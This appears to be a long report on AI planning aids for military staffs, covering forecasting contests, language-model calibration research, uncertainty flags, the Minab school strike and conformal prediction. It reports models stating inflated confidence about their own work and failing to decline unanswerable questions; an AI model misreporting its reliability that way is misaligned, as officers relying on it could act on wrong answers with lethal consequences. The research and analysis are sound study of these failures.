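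The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this and adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their forecasts. Both criticisms are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

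Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a newer contest that avoids the old baseline. In the summer of 2026, it matched ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On questions of this kind, the best AI systems and the best people now forecast about equally well.

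Good Judgment's complaint about market prices matters more for a military staff, because there are no betting markets on questions such as whether an infantry company will reach a bridge. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the betting odds on an event, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those odds. A system that gets much of its accuracy from other people's forecasts may do considerably worse without them. No one has published a test of the 2026 systems on real military plans.

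A low Brier score also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. If an enemy attacks 5% of convoys, software that answers "5%" every time will score about 0.05, which looks excellent, but it won't help anyone choose a convoy to protect. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which examines forecasts on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares models with the base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened.

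*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives a military example with an older model, GPT-4o. The model predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple regression that was not given the countries' names caught all five, but also raised about 17 false alarms. Newer models may do better, but the regression takes little enough computing power to run alongside any of them.

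### Forecasting what a plan would change

Most forecasting contests are about whether something will happen, but a commander wants to compare what will happen if the company takes the road with what will happen if it takes the track. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them. Experts there told him they expected gradual improvement, but that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

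Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose commanders use the road mainly when scouts have found it clear. Companies that take the road will arrive safely more often, and software that learns from their records may recommend the road on a night when nobody has scouted it. The staff needs to know how sending this company by road would affect its chance of arriving safely, with everything else about the night held fixed.

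Real operations can't settle such questions, because the battalion sees the result of only one choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines how the forecast can also decide which choice gets tested. If the software gives the road a 40% chance, the commander takes the track, and nobody finds out whether 40% was right. Software that was too pessimistic about roads could therefore go uncorrected for years.

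Researchers can use simulations to check a forecast without waiting for a long record of successes and failures. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) stopped several computer simulations partway, described the situation to 24 language models and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each simulation 1,000 times from the same point with different random events, and took the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability. They could then compare, for example, a forecast of 70% with a true probability of 55%.

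The simulation closest to war was Freeciv, a strategy game in which five civilisations compete. On questions whose true probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate from other games. The best model typically missed the true probability by about 32 percentage points, compared with 27 for the base rate. For rare events, with an average probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. When Lee and colleagues revealed a relevant new fact, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. After a report of an ambush, a planning aid with this fault would correctly lower its estimate of a plan's chance of success, but the new estimate could still be on the wrong side of the commander's threshold.

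The models did better in a city simulator, where 17 of the 24 beat the base rate on the same kind of question. In a simulated epidemic, every model compared used the news of a vaccination campaign well enough to beat a forecast that ignored it. Without vaccination, only seven models beat a few standard epidemic equations applied to the same starting data. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the results probably understate what current models can do with more reasoning and tools for calculation. Still, the equations' performance is one more reason to have an ordinary program calculate fuel and march times.

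### When nobody agrees on the odds

Some soldiers and scholars reject any attempt to calculate a military plan's probability of success. James Mattis, then an American general and later Secretary of Defense, wrote in 2008 that "it is not scientifically possible to predict the outcome of an action" in war. There may be no stable success rate to estimate from past operations, because a small event can change a battle, and an enemy who sees nine out of ten convoys use a road safely may ambush the next one.

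*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. Davis (2012) describes how the American research organisation RAND came to treat deep uncertainty as a distinct problem in national-security analysis. In robust decision making, RAND's best-known method for dealing with it, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which the plan fails.

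Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for a water agency in California. Analysts tested the agency's long-term plan against 200 possible futures, with different assumptions about climate, costs and how well the agency would carry out the plan. The plan missed its cost target in 120 of them. The misses came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching underground stores, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The agency added more recycling and storage to the plan, and a review every five years with corrections if supply fell behind. The revised plan missed the target in 25 of the 200 futures.

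*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to choosing a mix of munitions. In the bridge example, a staff could vary the enemy's position, the weather and the breakdown rate to find the combinations that make the road plan fail. It could then add a scout at the crossroads with orders to turn the company back if the enemy is there. The staff could make this improvement without first agreeing on the chance of an ambush.

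But the staff may still have to choose between plans that fail in different futures. Suppose the company finds the extra fuel it needs for the track, which then has a 75% chance of success whether or not the enemy is waiting on the road. The road has a 95% chance without an ambush and 30% with one. The track is the robust choice, but the road is better on average unless the probability of an ambush is above about 31%. If that probability is really 10%, the road's chance of success is 88.5%, and choosing the track gives up 13.5 percentage points.

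Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support an action without believing that its chance of success is high enough to make it worthwhile. Similarly, a commander who chooses the track either thinks an ambush is fairly likely or cares more about avoiding the worst case than about the average. Either way, the commander gives the ambush more weight. Counting futures also relies on an assumption about probability, because 25 failures out of 200 are better than 120 only if those 25 are not much likelier than the rest.

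This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify giving a single confident figure. The commander at the bridge needs to know only whether the chance of an ambush is above or below 31%, and officers may well agree on that even if they would never agree on an exact probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, similarly complains that decision makers can do little with a forecast given as a single probability unless they also know what it is based on and what would change it. A planning aid could show the 31% threshold beside its own estimate and list the reports that estimate depends on. If the estimate is 10%, the staff can take the road and keep watching for news. If it is 28%, a single report from the crossroads could change the choice.

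## Whether language models know how often they are right

To estimate a plan's chance of success, a language model has to answer many smaller questions, such as how much fuel the company has or whether any report mentions mines on the road. Officers rarely have time to check every answer before the order is due. If the model's confidence were reliable, they could check only the low-confidence answers.

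### Three sources of a confidence figure

The first source is the model's token probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a piece of a word), it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Suppose the model writes "paved road", with a probability of 0.8 for "paved" and then 0.9 for "road". The probability of the whole phrase is the product, 0.72. Longer answers get lower products simply because they are longer, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. With each word counted as one token, that is the square root here, about 0.85.

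This figure measures how likely the model was to write those words, which may differ from how likely they are to be true. If the model was almost as likely to write "main road", another name for the same route, both answers get a low figure even though they recommend the same thing. Reasoning step by step can instead raise the figure. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C rises, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Many companies also don't let users see these probabilities.

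Another source of confidence estimates is agreement between repeated answers. If a staff asks the same question ten times and seven answers recommend the road, agreement is 70%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "paved road" and "main road", and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. This measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a model misreads the fuel report the same way every time, its answers will agree even if they are wrong.

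The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a probability, which is called verbalized confidence. This works with any model and needs only one run. But the model generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often those people are right, so calibration has to come from outside the model. Their company builds an alternative to language models, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

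### What tuning does to confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models that have learned from text but have not yet been tuned are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Tuning makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. One likely reason is that the people who rate a model's answers prefer ones that sound sure.

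Test scoring adds to the problem because most tests give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a developer who trains a model for high scores rewards guessing. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent with themselves, says that calibration can get even worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

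Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. An officer might therefore get a better estimate by pasting the answer into a new conversation, without endorsing it, and asking there how likely it is to be right.

### Too sure on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2025 and earlier on questions about trivia, science, logic, reading and life expectancy, and asked them to judge whether other answers were true. The models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, getting only 59% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on the science and reading questions.

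Psychologists have found the same hard-easy effect in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, while its confidence falls only from 90% to 75%. It is then underconfident by 5 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones.

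Expected calibration error measures the average size of such gaps. Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a planning aid answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers 90% confidence, and 75% of those are right. It gives the other 40 answers 60% confidence, and 65% of those are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. The aid got 71 answers right in all, so its calibration error would have been zero if it had given every answer 71% confidence.

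In the life-expectancy test, each prompt gave a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models estimated the age at death and the probability that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues could calculate the true probability from American life tables. The average calibration error was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

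The two groups' guesses were almost equally good. The reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right, and their average confidence was 53.5%. For the chat models, the figures were 52.8% and 66.5%. The reasoning models were therefore better mainly at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. Some were also larger than the chat models, so the extra reasoning may not be the only cause. The models were still overconfident on hard guesses and underconfident on easy ones. When a guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34% and the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%.

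### Fifteen models and one volunteer

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) compares more recent models with a person. The benchmark put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions required exact arithmetic or imagining how objects move. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for something the models could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

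The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each had a Brier score of 0.103, and the single human tester had 0.105. A model that guessed at random among four answers and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

The baseline makes some of those five models look worse than they were, because a model that got 75% of the answers right and always gave its confidence as 75% would also score 0.1875. It would be fairer to compare each model's score with the one it would get by always giving its own average accuracy as its confidence.

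| | Right answers | Brier score | Score with the same confidence every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The human did best by this comparison, giving fewer right answers than the top two models but having a better sense of which ones were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better a guide to whether an answer was right than its average accuracy, and Flash-Lite's was a worse one, although Flash-Lite is the newer model. But the comparison included only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it can't show how people in general compare with models. One researcher wrote all the questions, and none resembled military staff work.

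### Newer models and longer jobs

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's tests, shows that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These results don't show whether its stated confidence was accurate.

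Outside researchers have tested some recent models on longer tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models search a large set of invented finance and insurance documents for answers to 41 questions, a task similar to a staff officer's search through reports. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and had a second copy of each model review the finished code. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics, then had it try.

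| Job | Model | Average confidence | Right or successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search (answers with at least 90% confidence) | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Document search (answers with at least 90% confidence) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% |
| Programming | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Programming | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Open mathematics problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

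The gap is generally larger where success is rarer, as the hard-easy effect predicts, although the models and tasks also differ. Sánchez's scoring program sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the gaps in document search may be smaller than they look.

More information did not reliably help the models judge their work. In one programming task, a model's estimated chance of success rose from 45% before any code existed to 82% after it saw a plausible solution, which failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Consulting models from several companies also offers little protection. In 87% of the tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before starting on whether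 they would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The mathematics result partly reflects how the problems were chosen. Khaitan and colleagues had the model select them, keeping only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Selecting problems this way tends to favour those whose difficulty the model has underestimated. Similarly, when a planning aid writes twenty plans and recommends the one it rates highest, it can end up recommending a plan it has overrated.

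The model's estimates were still useful for ranking. It solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, but only five of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have the higher estimate 71% of the time, counting ties as half (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% by chance. A staff could use such estimates to decide which plan to study first. But a commander who needs at least a 67% chance of success before attacking could not rely on the number itself.

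### What the stated number leaves out

Some models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied the activations of three models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In one model, the probe's predictions had a 0.80 correlation with the actual success rate.

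A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost at right angles: their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). The model therefore made little use of the information about its accuracy when stating its confidence.

Asking for the solution and the confidence in one response made this worse. In a related comparison, the confidence and accuracy directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it also solved the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were partly opposed. A military staff could try asking for the confidence in a separate request, which takes little extra effort.

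In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the correct one, and asked again how sure it was. In some cases its confidence fell sharply. By comparing the activations before and after the replacement, they traced most of the excess confidence to a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later stages of processing.

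These findings count against the strongest form of Vandeventer and colleagues' argument. The number a model states is generated text, but a better estimate can exist inside the model. Both studies mostly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts in training), so the findings may not apply to the largest models.

### Steering, training and later correction

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then pushed its activations along the confidence direction until its stated confidence roughly matched the estimate. On mathematics questions, this cut the three models' calibration errors from 0.149 to 0.037, from 0.351 to 0.033, and from 0.360 to 0.107. An army could do this with a model it runs on its own computers, but not with one it can reach only through a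 company's website.

Training can reward accurate confidence directly by using a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states c, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

This is smallest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing on average by exaggerating. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a reward that combines this penalty with a point for a right answer:

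reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence scores just below 0.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately is difficult because the model learns only from the confidence levels it produces. In the three models that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, so training could rarely reward low confidence. After such training, one model's success rate was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its confidence was less than 10% lower.

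Their remedy is to show the model examples with a full range of confidence levels before the reward training begins. The target confidence for each example is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 60% of its attempts, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. On 16 tests, this preparation reduced calibration error with all five training methods they tried, and accuracy stayed about the same.

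Training a model to state its confidence can also make its answers less accurate. Cacioli (2026) found this with a small model in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. His first attempt used almost only high-confidence examples and failed. When he added questions the model usually got wrong, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 55% to 77%. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%, and its share of right answers to trivia questions fell from 57% to 50%.

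*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests a method for multi-step tasks that scores the model's confidence at every step against the final result. In simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but still had trouble telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A planning aid with this limitation might warn that river crossings are difficult but fail to identify which of three crossing plans is bad.

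Later correction adjusts a model's stated confidence without changing the model, as the crude program did with the officials' 90% judgments in Friedman's survey. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating stated confidence to actual success. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, and the model's reviews had ranked a successful task above a failed one only 58% of the time. The corrected figures would mostly lie near the average success rate of 35%, so they would be well calibrated but not much help in choosing between tasks.

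Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced calibration error less, to 0.30, but may help some models rank successes above failures. With Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of ranking a success above a failure rose from 55% to 64%, although a difference that size could be due to luck. A staff can combine the two methods by asking the aid to find faults in a plan before rating it, then using past results to correct the rating.

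### From quiz questions to plans

An officer can quickly check whether a planning aid copied a fuel figure correctly or found the right deadline in the division's order, so an army can collect thousands of such answers and use them to correct the aid's confidence on similar tasks. Its confidence about whether an enemy will defend a bridge is harder to correct this way, because there are few outcomes to learn from and they come late.

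A correction based on the first type of question could make the aid's confidence less accurate on the second. Suppose that answers the aid gives with 80% confidence are right 90% of the time about supplies but only 50% of the time about the enemy. A correction learned from supply questions would raise every 80% to 90%, increasing the aid's overconfidence about the enemy from 30 percentage points to 40. This could easily happen, since Michael and colleagues found the same models underconfident on some subjects and overconfident on others.

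Training seems to carry over somewhat better. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and found improvements on general reasoning too. Cacioli's training on trivia had a weaker effect on a broader exam, raising the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 54% to 62%. But all these questions had known answers, and none involved an opponent trying to make the answer wrong.

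War games could supply outcomes much faster than wars, but an aid that learned from a thousand simulated attacks would be calibrated only to the simulated enemy. Exercises in which officers command the enemy would be better, but an army can run far fewer of them.

A planning aid should keep a separate record of its accuracy on each type of question and show it next to the stated confidence. An officer might see that answers given with 90% confidence had been right 460 times out of 500 on fuel, but three times out of five on enemy intentions. The fuel answers would then need a quick check at most, but five cases are too few to show how reliable the aid's 90% confidence is on enemy intentions.

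## How a system can flag what it does not know

A planning aid has to show the limits of what it knows. An officer can't tell from its good record on past fuel questions that tonight's fuel report is out of date, or that nobody has asked whether the bridge can carry the vehicles.

### Four kinds of unknown

A system needs separate flags for missing facts, old or contradictory data, missions unlike those it was built on, and events nobody considered, since any of these can make a plan go wrong.

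| What is unknown | What the bridge plan could show |
|---|---|
| A missing fact that the system can name | "No report gives the bridge's weight limit. Ask the engineers by 17:00." |
| Stale or conflicting data | "The company reports 1,800 litres of fuel, but the supply officer reports 1,500." |
| A case unlike those the system was built on | "The speed estimate comes from marches in dry weather. The forecast is for snow." |
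| A possibility nobody has modelled | "This plan allows for an enemy who defends the bridge, blocks the road or withdraws, and for nothing else." |

A flag is more useful if it also shows how the problem would affect the plan. The road uses 1,440 litres, so the company can reach the bridge with either fuel figure. The 30 km detour uses all 1,800 litres, so if the supply officer is right, a roadblock would leave the company stranded.

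An ordinary program can find many missing facts by checking the plan against a list of what every road march needs. Language models can add facts that are not on the list, but in MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis, they missed most of what the commander would still need to know.

A system can't flag a specific possibility that nobody has thought of, but it can list the possibilities it did consider. An officer might then notice that the list leaves out refugees crossing the bridge. The system can also set an alarm that works whatever the cause of the problem. If the company is due halfway along the road at 03:30 and hasn't got there by 03:50, it reports back and the staff reviews the plan, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong.

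### Labels and lists of assumptions

Stale data are easier to catch if every input carries its source and the date someone last observed what it describes. The date of the last edit isn't enough, because a clerk can copy a ten-year-old entry into a new file. The system also has to compare the age of the observation with how fast the thing changes. An enemy patrol's position may be useless after an hour, while a hill's position will still be accurate years later. If one building in fifty changes its use each year, about 13% of seven-year-old labels will be wrong.

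Showing sources matters because a summary can hide them. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, comments on a false, AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo. She says that bad officers never questioned where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

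A planning aid can combine these labels with a list of the plan's assumptions, ranked by how much damage each would do if wrong. The top of the list for the road plan might look like this.

| Assumption | Source and age | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is standing | Photograph, nine days | The mission has to change |
| The road is open | Patrol, two days | Detour, arrival at 05:45, no fuel left |
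| The company averages 40 km/h | Last 20 night marches | At 36 km/h, arrival at 05:20 instead of 05:00 |
| The company has 1,800 litres | Its own report, three hours | With 10% less, 180 litres left instead of 360 |

The staff should send someone to look at the bridge before it spends time on the speed estimate. Ranking the assumptions still takes judgment, because one that would be disastrous if wrong but is almost certainly true may deserve less attention than one that would do less harm but is probably false. The ranking also covers only the assumptions that a person or program has written down. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned and commented on, warns that more complex planning software contains more assumptions, and that machine learning can create assumptions that nobody wrote. A staff can list the handful of assumptions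 in a fuel calculation, but a language model that recommends the road may depend on many that nobody can list.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

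The main facts about the data are fairly well established. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed it as a military site. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis which found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that satellite pictures showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website.

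An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. American doctrine also includes an optional extra check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone ran it.

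The US military has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. By 11 March, a military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026). In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the same and called the strike a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that American forces had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

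The main dispute about AI concerns Maven's role. According to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by EconoTimes, Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some officers at US Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the analysts who built the target lists, and Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information. The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Forecast International considers at least one account of Claude's role inaccurate.

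The accounts from Bloomberg and Semafor are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have carried it onto a strike list within minutes. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes a similar point when it says that asking whether AI mistook the school for a target is too narrow. It would help to know what Maven displayed to the officers, especially whether they could see how old the label was.

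A date on the label might not have been enough, though. According to the UN mission, American forces also had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officers with a fresh report could easily have taken it as confirmation of an old label. The flag would have needed to raise the more specific question of whether anybody had recently checked what the building was used for.

*Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity, and the rules for refreshing old targets are stricter. But Maven can't correct the official database, so a person still has to.

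Someone must also be there to act on a flag. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up work. Bloomberg found that no specialists in civilian harm had assessed the school before the strike, and linked this partly to staff cuts.

### Cases unlike the past

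Systems often fail under distribution shift, when the cases they meet differ from those they were built or tested on. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial pictures. If it was trained on pictures of Houston, it may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. The paper also notes that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

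A system can detect unfamiliar cases by measuring how far each new case lies from past ones. Suppose the temperature on past night marches averaged 12°C, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6 degrees. If tonight's temperature will be −9°C, which is 21 degrees or 3.5 standard deviations below the average, the system flags its estimate of marching speed. The system should also check combinations of facts. If heavy trucks have always used roads and light trucks have used tracks, a heavy truck on a track is a new case, even though heavy trucks and tracks are both familiar. For pictures and text, developers can make the same comparison using a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input).

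A detector of unfamiliar inputs may flag harmless cases, such as a cold night on a cleared road, which need not slow anyone down. More seriously, it may miss a danger that looks familiar, since an enemy can plan an ambush for a night that looks like the others. The ICRC warns that such deception can quickly make training data obsolete. The detector would probably also have missed the error at Minab, because an entry for a Revolutionary Guard building looks ordinary in a database of Iranian military sites.

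DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, announced in 2019, aimed to build systems that report how well they perform a task under particular conditions and how much experience they have of those conditions. DARPA gave the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts, and the other with 99% accuracy, based on fewer than 100.

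The second car is the better choice despite its shorter record. If its true accuracy were only 90%, it would almost certainly have made more than one mistake in about 100 attempts. This reasoning assumes that the earlier nights were like tonight, so a planning aid that reports its experience should describe the conditions as well as the number of cases.

### When to hand over the question

Once a system can tell that it is on weak ground, it needs a rule for when to stop. Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the question to a person, when confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If p is the chance that the answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and H the cost of having a person check, the system should hand the question over when

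(1 − p) × W > H

Suppose an officer can check a fuel figure in 10 minutes, and acting on a wrong one means the staff must spend 100 minutes replanning. The aid should then answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer would mean bombing a school, no realistic confidence is high enough, and a person should check every time.

The rule works only if the confidence figure is accurate. A 90% threshold would let too many wrong answers through if the model were as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol was in Sánchez's document search.

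Language models also tend to answer questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had a false premise, lacked a necessary detail or depended on outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models trained to reason step by step were worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

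Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But models can get better at giving right answers without getting better at declining to answer, and Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor. An army can run its own version of the test by deleting the fuel report from a set of orders, asking the aid how much fuel the company will have left at the bridge, and accepting only the answer that it can't tell.

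### A margin based on past errors

Conformal prediction, a method that the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a system's past errors into a margin around its next forecast. Suppose an aid has forecast the arrival times of 99 night marches, and the staff has recorded how many minutes each forecast was off. The staff sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a margin that should hold 90% of the time, it takes the error in position

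(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

If the 90th smallest error is 40 minutes, a forecast of 05:00 becomes "between 04:20 and 05:40", which is entirely before the 06:00 deadline.

This works because, if tonight's march is the same sort of march as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the margin holds 90% of the time. The method works with a language model as well as a formula because the argument doesn't depend on how the aid makes its forecasts, though poor forecasts lead to a wide margin.

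The guarantee fails when new marches differ from old ones. Suppose the old errors were spread evenly between 0 and about 44 minutes, so that a margin of 40 minutes covered 90% of them. If snow doubles every error, errors on new marches run from 0 to about 89 minutes, and the same margin covers only 45% of them, although the aid still labels it "90%".

Even without a change in the weather, the guarantee is an average over all marches. Imagine that 80% of marches use roads and 20% use tracks. The margin could hold for 97.5% of the road marches and only 60% of the track marches, and the average would still be 90%:

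0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

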